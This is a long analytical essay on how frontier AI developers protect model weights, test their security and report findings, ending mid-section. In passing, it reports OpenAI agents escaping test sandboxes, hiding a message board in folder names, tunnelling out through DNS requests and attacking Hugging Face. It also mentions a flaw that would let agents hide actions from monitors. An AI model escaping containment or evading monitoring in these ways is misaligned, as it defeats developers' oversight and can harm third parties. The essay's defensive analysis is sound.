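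Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and provide specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, put more of the responsibility on the companies, saying they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

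Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Protothema reports. Anthropic came close to conceding the point about states, saying that defending against advanced state attackers needed more investment. It also called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security on which government and industry must cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, but its reply is too general to check.

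The Israeli site ynet's article on the same story, *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US"), adds that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. This offers little reassurance, because state operations rarely become public.

A company just below SL3 may have a gap that a criminal gang could use, so it should test its security against criminals as well as spies. Several accounts take the rating to mean that states can get in but ordinary criminals cannot, which is roughly right for a company that fully meets SL3.

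### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's own documents make the rating easy to believe. In the appendices of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists three kinds of attacker that its ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop:

- state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build attacks on software flaws nobody has reported
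- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic calls any insider "sophisticated" who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The term is misleading because it applies regardless of skill or training. A disgruntled engineer with no experience of spying would count if her job let her request access to the weights.

RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders with real access, so Anthropic's stated aim leaves out part of what SL3 is supposed to cover, regardless of what the unnamed assessors found. Some of the company's controls, such as two-party approval, should still make theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that these controls are enough.

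Anthropic has changed its reason for excluding the strongest attackers. A policy that Anthropic reproduced in May 2025 left out targeted state attacks because further testing should confirm that the model would not add much to what those attackers could already do. That reason implies that stronger protection was unnecessary. By February 2026, Anthropic's explanation was that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

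The models behind these protections have also become more valuable since the May 2025 report, which accompanied Claude Opus 4. By August 2026, Anthropic had Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that it used only internally. The commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions, and writes that it would be "extremely bad" if somebody stole the internal model.

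According to the security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote in the August report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new exploits. The admission about itself is good evidence, since a company has little to gain from exaggerating its own weakness. The claim about its competitors is weaker, because Anthropic cannot inspect their networks and its own shortfall looks more acceptable if everybody shares it. But that claim agrees with Rosen's view of OpenAI, and no developer has published a test that contradicts it.

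The blogger also reports that Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because of its other defences. As Anthropic checks its customers more strictly and hides more of its models' reasoning, competitors find it more expensive to train imitations on the models' answers, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A developer that tightens access to its products should therefore expect more attempts to steal the weights.

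Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked the August report as a whole. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold it to its public mission, can request an external review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for this one.

### Tests that developers disclose

Anthropic has disclosed more security tests than most of its competitors, but it usually says only that a test took place and describes the outcome in general terms. The table combines Anthropic's May 2025 report with its later statements.

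| What was examined | Who examined it | What Anthropic discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls, up to May 2025 | Red teams | The exercises revealed overlooked gaps | How many exercises, with what goals, and how far the teams got |
| The first design of the ASL-3 controls | Outside auditors | They made "important suggestions" | The suggestions, and which ones it adopted |
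| General security management | Certification auditors | It holds four certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 | The auditors' detailed results |
| Monitoring of internal AI use, February and March 2026 | A METR staff member | Several new vulnerabilities, some since fixed | What they were |
| Transcripts of recent internal evaluations, August 2026 | Anthropic's automated monitors | No escapes from its sandboxes, but various faulty settings that models made use of | How many faults, and of what kind |
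| Internal systems, up to November 2026 | Anthropic | More than 18,000 security issues found and fixed | How serious they were, and how many remain |

None of these entries shows how much of a decoy weights file an attacker could copy out before someone stopped the transfer. Anthropic may well know. According to its 2025 report, penetration testers and red teams regularly simulate attacks on the company and look for weaknesses that could compromise the weights, so it probably has unpublished results.

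The certificates are the easiest entries to overrate, because neither SOC 2 Type 2 nor ISO 27001 requires anyone to try to steal a model. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both are useful evidence that a company follows its own procedures, but thousands of ordinary software companies hold them too.

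The figure of 18,000 comes from an essay of 30 November by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports his comment that the number is typical of AI-driven searches for flaws across the industry. It is the most specific number that any frontier developer has given about its internal security, but it is hard to interpret. If the search found nine in ten of the flaws, 2,000 remain, but that rises to 12,000 if it found only six in ten. One flaw that opens a path to the weights may also matter more than thousands of missing updates on machines that hold nothing valuable.

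The same essay describes highly restricted computing clusters for training and running Anthropic's most sensitive models. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Six weeks is a significant delay in an industry where, by his account, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. It shows that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but it is not a test of how well the new clusters would withstand an attack.

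Developers' announcements of security fixes can reveal more than their descriptions of tests. In August 2026 Anthropic described a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which it began in early April after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Among other changes, it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

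Each of these repairs implies an earlier weakness. At least some clusters must have allowed outgoing traffic by default nearly a year after Anthropic announced its first limits on outgoing data. The company called those limits preliminary in 2025, so this does not contradict what it said then, but it does show how much a short description of a control can leave out. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer, but Anthropic has not published the criteria.

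Anthropic's deletions have also become harder to interpret. The February 2026 report has a note marking a deletion beside two-party approval, so readers can tell which control has an unpublished detail. The six caveats deleted from the August report have no such label. Without labels, attackers get no hint about where to look, but outsiders also can't tell whether a weakness has moved, spread or gone away.

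Other developers have disclosed less. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that the security firm SpecterOps would test its defences with realistic simulated attacks on its office, cloud and production systems. It is unusual in the industry to name a red team and state its scope, but the announcement contained no results. Since then, the most detailed public evidence about OpenAI's defences has come from the escape of its own agents in summer 2026.

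Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a security level on RAND's scale for models that reach particular dangerous abilities. This makes its aims easier to compare with RAND's definitions, but testing is still needed to show whether the company has reached the recommended level. xAI's 2025 framework asserts that the company's security is sufficient to stop a motivated thief who lacks a state's backing, and gives no test result to support this. Meta's and Microsoft's 2025 frameworks describe how the companies intend to protect high-risk models, but do not show that the protection works.

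Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private, since a full report would help the next attacker. But that risk does not explain every missing number. A company could say, for example, that red teams tried to reach its weights four times last year and succeeded twice, without revealing how.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the best-known outside comparison of AI developers, gives almost no information about their security. It grades nine companies, not including Microsoft, on 37 indicators. A panel of seven experts read evidence gathered up to 3 June and assigned grades in six areas. Anthropic came first with C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with C. Meta received D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

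The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess practices such as spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create, such as helping criminals find flaws in other people's software.

Some of the Index's labels could mislead readers looking for security results. The indicator "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities" concerns rewards for finding problems in a model's behaviour. OpenAI leads the risk assessment area partly because of its external testing, which means tests of its models. Anthropic's first place is therefore not evidence that its weights are the best protected of the nine.

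Several companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. In its Index, the Future of Life Institute concludes that these frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A developer whose framework has these gaps could receive an alarming red-team report on its security and have no rule for what it must do next.

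Even this judgement is based on documents. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute had to assume that the companies' official statements were true. The evidence also predates the summer's escapes, Anthropic's August report and the ratings in the Financial Times.

### Red teams that publish their results

Results from real attacks are available only outside AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, sends red teams into large organisations and publishes some of what they find. It leaves out the organisations' names but describes each attack step by step, including the moments when defenders could have stopped it.

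In 2022 a CISA team attacked a large infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test. The team got in with phishing emails, moved between several sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. The organisation had a mature security programme, but its defenders never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Multi-factor authentication kept the team out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time before it could attack another.

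In an early 2023 test of a federal agency, the red team broke into a web server through a known flaw that the agency had not patched. After CISA reported the flaw to the few people who knew of the test, the agency took more than two weeks to install the available update. The team also used a fraudulent email to enter the agency's main office network, where it found administrators' login details stored without protection and took full control. It then crossed into a partner organisation that the agency's systems trusted. The defenders did not notice the intrusion for about five months.

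In five months, an attacker sending out data at 1 megabit per second, the lower of the two outbound limits considered earlier, could steal about 1.6 terabytes of model weights. That is most of a two-terabyte model, or all of a compressed copy. Even this strict limit would therefore have failed to prevent the theft at an organisation that took as long as this agency to detect an intruder.

In a third case, which CISA published in November 2024, the red team entered another infrastructure organisation through a web shell (a hidden page that lets its user run commands on a server) that an earlier security tester had left behind. The defenders found signs of the intrusion but did not act quickly enough, and the team took control of the network and several sensitive systems.

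These cases are useful examples, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because CISA chooses which exercises to publish and has reason to pick those with the most to teach. Its figures from larger numbers of tests are better evidence of what is common. In the 121 risk and vulnerability assessments CISA carried out in the 2022 fiscal year, 54 per cent of the successful attempts to get in used valid accounts. These included former employees' accounts that nobody had closed and administrators' accounts with default settings.

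The Bank of England's yearly summaries of its CBEST tests show which weaknesses testers find even at large, closely supervised firms that can usually pay for good security. The summaries group findings by theme and do not name the firms. Testers still find weak passwords, login details stored where an intruder can read them, accounts with more access than their owners need, networks with too few internal barriers, software that is out of date or badly configured, and monitoring that misses the attack. Staff also continue to fall for deception.

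### Which weaknesses probably carry over

AI developers should have some advantages over these organisations. Most are young companies with fewer old systems, and much of the damage in CISA's cases came from taking over Windows office networks, which a young, cloud-based company may hardly use. Anthropic's hardware keys should also defeat many of the fake login pages that work elsewhere. CISA's exact routes may therefore not exist on a developer's network.

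The more general faults, those in how people manage access and react to warnings, are likelier to carry over:

| Weakness in published tests | Form it could take at an AI developer | Likelihood that it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten or overpowered accounts | A former contractor's login, or a program that can read every copy of the weights | High |
| Warnings that nobody acts on | Staff take strange traffic from a research cluster for an experiment | High |
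| Too much trust between organisations | A supplier's or cloud provider's connection that leads to sensitive systems | High |
| Remains of earlier tests | Keys and tools left behind by a red team or by AI agents | High after large automated tests |
| Slow installation of updates | Old software on a cluster that nobody wants to interrupt during training | Moderate |
| Control of the whole office network | An administrator's account that opens every internal system | Depends on how the developer builds its network |

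Evidence from AI developers, as well as analogy, supports the first four ratings. Anthropic's repairs in the spring of 2026 included reducing permanent access and requiring services to prove their identity, which address the first and third rows. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview got in through a supplier's platform. At OpenAI, responders noticed the agents' activity weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and later agents reused keys that earlier ones had left behind. The likelihood of slow updates is more of a guess, because no developer has published how long its training clusters go without updates.

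Some of these faults may be worse at an AI developer than at a bank because of the pace of work. A bank's payment system changes slowly, and its staff know what normal traffic looks like. A developer's researchers start unusual jobs every day, move very large files and give AI agents broad permissions, which makes forgotten accounts and real thefts easier to overlook. Developers can partly compensate by using AI to search their own systems for flaws, as Anthropic's 18,000 repairs suggest, but somebody still has to decide to fix the flaws it finds.

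CISA's third case shows how that decision can go wrong. The organisation's security team had identified one of its weaknesses before the exercise, but its leaders gave the repair a low priority because they had misjudged how likely an attacker was to use the weakness and how much damage would follow.

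## From finding to fix inside the developer

Several people handle a finding between its discovery and a confirmed fix, and any of them can delay it, misjudge it or close it too early. The leaders in CISA's third case misjudged a finding, and AI developers have made similar mistakes.

### The warning, the attack story and the replay

Most findings can wait for the red team's report, but a workable rule is for testers to warn the control group at once if somebody without inside access could exploit a weakness before the report is due. For example, if testers find a working key to the weights storage on a public website, they should tell the control group within the hour. The control group can then cancel the key on some routine pretext, so that the defenders don't learn of the test, and give the testers a harmless substitute.

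Warnings from outsiders need an equally fast route. In September 2026 Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, the report sat in OpenAI's bug bounty programme until Wardle contacted friends at the company and its security chief. The official channel had not reached them, but they responded to Wardle, and OpenAI fixed the bug.

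After the exercise, the red team writes an attack story, which sets out in order what it did, what it saw, and which defence should have stopped it at each step. A list of separate flaws loses that order, so it doesn't show why a small flaw mattered. The story should include failed attempts, since a spy with more time might have completed them.

In the replay, the red team and the defenders go through the account of the attack and compare it with the defenders' records. For each step they ask whether any machine recorded it, whether an alarm went off, who saw the alarm, and what that person thought it meant. A replay that covered only the alarms would have missed much of what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer, when the leaders handling the July intrusion never heard about the agents' message board.

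### Why severity scores mislead

Many companies rank findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each software flaw from 0 to 10. The basic score is high if an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet without a login or a user's help, and could then read, change or disable a lot. This is a sensible way to compare thousands of unrelated flaws in widely used products. But the basic score covers one flaw at a time and ignores what an attacker could reach from the flawed machine at a particular company. Companies can fill in an optional adjustment that accounts for some of this. CVSS also doesn't cover faults outside software, such as an alarm that nobody reads.

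Testers can at first underestimate how serious a flaw is. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in a July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws that it at first thought were useless to attackers because other protections blocked them. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let the attacker remotely control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, as BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports, but the fix might have taken months if CAISI had stopped at its first judgement.

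In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman recounts asking a model to check his simple personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, many of them probably harmless alone but possibly dangerous in combination. Thirteen issues make 78 pairs and 286 sets of three, so nobody could check every combination at a large company by hand. The attack story removes much of this work because it already shows one combination that succeeds.

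### Five findings ranked twice

A hypothetical red team has copied a decoy weights file out of a developer's network and reports five findings:

- Outdated software on the company's events website lets anyone run code there. The site is on a rented server with no known connection to the company's network.
- A flaw in the remote-access server lets an attacker take over an employee's session.
- An old cost-reporting program can still read the weights, although it no longer needs to.
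- The help desk resets logins by phone without checking who is calling.
- At weekends, the alarm for large transfers goes to a mailbox that nobody reads.

The testers use CVSS where it fits and their own judgement, on the same scale, where it doesn't.

To steal the weights, an attacker has to get in, read them and copy them out. For this class of attacker, the remote-access flaw works 50 per cent of the time and the help desk route works 60 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, both fail 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of the time, so an attacker who tries both gets in 80 per cent of the time. Once inside, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of reading the weights through the cost program, and then a 60 per cent chance of copying them out before anyone reacts. The whole pathway therefore succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24 per cent of the time.

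Repairing either entrance closes it completely. Removing the cost program's permission cuts an attacker's chance of reading the weights to 10 per cent rather than zero, because other ways to read them remain. If the alarm goes to someone on duty, the attacker's chance of copying the weights out falls to 20 per cent.

| Finding | Severity score | Rank by score | Pathway's chance of success after this repair alone | Percentage points removed | Rank by pathway |
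|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events website | 9.8 | 1 | 24% | 0 | 5 |
| Remote-access server | 8.1 | 2 | 18% | 6 | 4 |
| Cost program's permission | 5.5 | 3 | 4.8% | 19.2 | 1 |
| Help desk resets | 4.3 | 4 | 15% | 9 | 3 |
| Weekend alarm | 3.1 | 5 | 8% | 16 | 2 |

A team with time for only two repairs this week would fix the website and the remote-access server if it chose by score, and a thief would still succeed 18 per cent of the time. If it chose by pathway, it would fix the permission and the alarm instead, reducing the thief's chance of success to 1.6 per cent.

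The points in the table can't simply be added together, so the team should recalculate after each repair. Closing only one entrance removes 6 or 9 points, depending on which, but closing both removes all 24, because an attacker who loses one entrance can use the other. In the calculation, that ends the pathway, but an attacker will probably find a third way in, which is a reason to start with the steps that every attacker has to take.

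The website still needs its update because an intruder could use the site to deceive visitors. It ranks last on the assumption that it has no connection to the company's network, which the testers should check. If a forgotten connection let intruders through nine times in ten, the pathway's chance of success would rise to 29.4 per cent. Updating the site would then lower that chance by 5.4 percentage points, more than closing either of the other entrances but still far less than fixing the permission or the alarm.

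### An owner, a deadline and a temporary barrier

Each repair needs a named person who has agreed to do it, and at a large company that person can be hard to find. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, which also promotes the company's security products, describes an internal campaign that involved more than 250 people and over 100 service areas. At first, staff had to track down the right team for each finding. After OpenAI automated the search, teams accepted 90.6 per cent of the assignments. That rate is good for single flaws, but if mistakes are independent, four findings on one pathway would all go to the right owner only 67 per cent of the time. Another person should therefore be responsible for the whole pathway and not mark it as fixed until all its repairs have passed a retest together.

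OpenAI also found that 37 per cent of its findings were duplicates. Merging them saves work, but if two reports of the same flaw involve different attack pathways, the merged record should list both, because a flaw that serves two pathways is more important to fix.

Once the red team proves that a pathway to the weights works, the developer needs two deadlines, both counted from then. The first, perhaps 24 hours, is for a temporary barrier, such as cancelling an account, lowering an outbound data limit or taking a server offline. The second is for the permanent fix. The barrier should have an expiry date, because people stop worrying about a problem once it is blocked.

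OpenAI's response in early July 2026 shows that resuming work after quick fixes can leave a developer open to close variants of the attack it has just blocked. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the weak points it had found in the package service, and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. A day after the evaluations resumed, agents rebuilt their message board by writing messages in folder names instead of files, and they soon got out again through a different unknown flaw.

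### Fixes that reach the machines, and retests

Engineers may approve a fix weeks before it takes effect. In its campaign, OpenAI found a gap between the patches merged into its code and those running on its machines. The same gap occurs in software that many companies share. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), developers of the data-compression tool Brotli fixed the cause of a serious flaw in its source code in February 2026, when nobody knew it was a security problem, but released no new version at the time. Users of the published version stayed exposed for months, until OpenAI's agents found that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

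A retest starts by repeating the original attack on the live system. One failed attempt can prove very little. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. Without a fix, a single attempt would still fail about half the time, but five in a row would all fail only about 3 per cent of the time.

The team then tries variants of the attack. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut many of the connections its models might use to get online but kept some for measurements, logs and logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI later had teams of agents attack the remaining services, they found weaknesses in almost all of them. A retest limited to the July attack would have missed these weaknesses.

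By then OpenAI had had another escape. On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot by hiding its questions in requests to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training and all tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also added blocks at two independent layers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, wondered whether the company would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this". Training resumed on 1 October, and later that month OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without any live internet access. This closes many routes at once, so it is much closer to a root-cause repair than the July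 changes were.

Whoever makes a repair should not also confirm it. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified this. Developers should record such a finding as "reported fixed" and keep it open until someone independent has tried the exploit again.

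### Who may accept a risk

Developers sometimes choose to leave a finding unfixed, for instance because the fix would require rebuilding a cluster's network during a training run. They should then write a risk acceptance that records who made the decision, why, when it expires, and which temporary safeguard applies. It should also list events that would cancel it, such as putting a more capable model on the same servers.

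The person who signs should be senior enough to answer for the worst outcome. The training run's manager is a poor choice because they gain from the delay and would not have to explain the loss of the weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers a possible model, in which a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework covers safeguards for models with dangerous abilities, but the same division of roles would suit decisions about a pathway to the weights. The head of security would recommend, the chief executive would decide, and the committee would see every acceptance.

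Leaders should accept or reject the risk from each pathway as a whole. In the worked example, four managers could each accept one modest-looking weakness without anyone accepting the overall 24 per cent chance of losing the weights.

Staff also accept risks without describing their decisions that way. When OpenAI's on-call responders advised on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to stop, they in effect accepted a risk for the whole company and for Hugging Face. Dismissing a warning as a false alarm can also amount to accepting a risk. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its rules for dismissals. A second person could also recheck a random sample of dismissed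 warnings.

### Anthropic's spring and OpenAI's August

In early April 2026 Anthropic prioritised strengthening its defences over other work, including research where necessary. It had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, that staff were using autonomous agents on a scale its access rules weren't designed for, and that new infrastructure was being added too fast for a security team of fixed size to keep up. Besides the 150 or so reassigned product engineers, some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features.

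If each of those engineers stayed for ten weeks, the effort came to 1,500 person-weeks, or 25 times the work of five people attacking a bank for 12 weeks. A developer that budgets for the red team but not for repairs leaves out most of the work.

The exit criteria were probably the best feature of the plan. Engineers who return to their old jobs on a fixed date can leave the hardest repairs unfinished. Strict exit criteria prevent this, provided that somebody else judges whether the engineers have met them.

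Anthropic used a similar rule elsewhere that month. It froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because faults were arriving faster than staff could assess them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and let each one back only after it had been repaired and recertified. Most of these faults affected training quality, such as tasks that rewarded cheating, but a developer could treat a failed security control the same way.

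The effort left gaps, including evaluations, as the summer's incidents showed. In late October, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

OpenAI's big repair effort came after years of internal warnings. Five people told Reuters that some staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

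Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reports that executives told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said it appreciated the concerns but disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the breach before he joined.

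The clearest case came months before the attack on Hugging Face, when two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no new protections followed. Researchers often modified their testing sandboxes, and three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not always checked those changes for security problems.

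In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach internal systems. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

In August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reportedly moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. Reuters had this from one person, but OpenAI later gave a similar figure, saying that 25 per cent of its product engineers had taken part in its previous security sprint (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*). That sprint was probably the 250-person campaign described earlier, in which staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Fixes that took less than a day are unlikely to have all been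 difficult, so some of these issues had probably been waiting for attention.

OpenAI disputes that it has neglected security. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and that its recent actions show the security programme "doing its job". It told The New York Times that it had acted immediately on flaws reported by outside researchers, but that it needed to move faster. In November it announced another sprint, with Cathedral's help, and bug bounties of up to $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

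Most of the critics are unnamed, and warnings that managers acted on rarely reach reporters, so outsiders can't tell what share of warnings OpenAI ignored. The emails about monitoring are harder to dismiss, because reporters saw them and the models then escaped from tests that lacked that monitoring.

### What security costs research

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Security measures do take time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the models it planned to release next. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to safer environments. The new monitoring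 used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitored, so with a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do about a sixth less of the monitored work.

Isolation also takes away things that researchers use. To train without the live internet, OpenAI had to build a large, searchable store of copied web pages. One of its security engineers had said anonymously in September that the company could not simply disconnect its models, because training draws on many different tools and thousands of researchers build and alter the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted this would be worthwhile for one company acting alone.

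But leaving a weakness open can also delay research. Suppose a repair would hold up a training run for three days, and the open weakness could lead to a two-week pause like the one in August. The repair saves time on average if it lowers the chance of that pause by more than about 21 percentage points (3 ÷ 14). This calculation leaves out the harm to other companies and the possible loss of the weights. The repair can still be hard to justify, because one team bears the whole three-day delay and the avoided pause doesn't show up in anyone's schedule.

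### What keeps a fix in place

Someone therefore needs the authority to stop work without first having to settle objections about the schedule. In the September escape, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. About two and a half hours passed before someone did. OpenAI had already promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A sensible rule would let any responder stop a run alone but require a second signature, from security, to restart it.

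Repairs also need funding after the emergency ends. A developer that finds 150 serious flaws a month and fixes 100 adds 600 to its backlog every year. If a sprint clears 600, the backlog will be back to its earlier size a year later. Keeping some of the reassigned engineers on repairs permanently would do more than holding a larger sprint every summer.

When a release depends on security work, everyone working on the release shares the security deadline. Anthropic (2026) says its safety policy worked as an "internal forcing function" because requiring safeguards before a launch pushed the company to build them faster. But such conditions can weaken. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes the security goals in its new roadmap as public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves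 from one stage to the next, which the company admits slows releases. OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

A company is under the most pressure to waive a condition that applies only at launch, because by then it has spent the money and may have announced a date. An earlier condition, such as keeping a new model's weights off a cluster until the cluster has passed its retest, is easier to enforce.

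The people who test and retest should not report to the manager whose systems they attack. Employees told The New York Times that Brockman and Stuckey made many of OpenAI's day-to-day security decisions and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. Even a separate team can be vulnerable if it depends on the leaders it assesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July, which OpenAI denies. A developer could protect its testers by giving a board committee control over their budget and the hiring and firing of their head. Employees should be able to send warnings to the same committee. As far as the reports show, the two who wrote about monitoring wrote only to executives who had a release date to meet.

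## Reporting to boards, auditors, regulators and the public

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring wrote to executives, who could have changed the release date. Directors, auditors, regulators and the public also make decisions that depend on how secure a developer is, but few of them will read a red team's report. A developer has to tell each of them enough to decide well without revealing how to steal the model.

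### What each audience needs

The simplest way to decide what goes into a report is to start from the decision its reader has to make.

| Audience | What they decide | What they need | What they should not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | How to close the route | Every step and time that concerns their systems | Steps on systems they don't run, and the names of colleagues the testers fooled |
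| Board | Whether to pay for a repair, delay a release or accept the risk | The possible loss, the class of attacker, the cost of the repair and what nobody knows yet | Logins and network addresses, or a score in place of the result |
| Auditor | Whether the company's claims are true | The full report and the raw records, on the company's own machines | Copies to take away |
| Regulator | Whether the company obeyed the law, and whether other companies face the same danger | The outcome, the dates, proof of the repair and any public claim that the test disproved | Working attack tools and usable keys |
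| Public | Whether to trust the company, and what to ask of lawmakers | The number of tests, the attackers they imitated, the successes and the overdue repairs | Anything that shortens a thief's search while the route is open |

Bad news tends to get milder by the time it reaches the board, because each manager who summarises it has some reason to make it sound better. The lead tester should therefore read the board's version before it goes out, and directors should be able to question the tester without the head of security in the room.

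### One finding in four reports

Suppose a red team starts with an ordinary engineer's account and copies 40 gigabytes of a decoy weights file out of a developer's network before anyone stops it. The smallest copy that would be useful to a thief is 125 gigabytes, and the developer's pass mark is 25. The engineers get their report the next morning:

> At 4 p.m. on 3 March we used an engineer's account to read a key from a settings file on the build server. The nightly backup program uses this key, which opens every saved model in the evaluation cluster without a second person's approval. We sent the decoy out through the metrics service at 10 megabits per second. The volume alarm went off at 7.30 p.m., but nobody on the shift was responsible for it. An analyst cut the connection at 1 a.m. Please withdraw the key, put the backup program under two-party approval and make someone responsible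 for the alarm. On 24 March another firm will repeat the attack and try three variants.

The board gets a shorter report that asks for a decision:

> A criminal gang that had taken over one engineer's account could have copied about a third of a usable version of our newest model before we stopped it, which is above our limit of a fifth. The rule that two people must approve access did not cover one automatic program. We have blocked the route for now. The permanent repair would delay the next release by a week, which the head of security recommends. If you prefer to release first, the chief executive will have to accept the risk in writing until 30 April. We do not yet know whether other programs have the same access.

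The regulator hears after the retest:

> On 3 March, outside testers who started with an engineer's account removed 40 gigabytes of a decoy file from a protected cluster in nine hours. They did not remove any real weights. Our access records show no other misuse of this route, but they go back only 14 months. We blocked the route on 4 March and finished the repair on 17 March. On 24 March, a second firm found the route closed. Our published framework said that two people approve all access to unreleased weights, but this was untrue of one program from January until 4 March.

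The public version appears in July, as part of a half-yearly summary:

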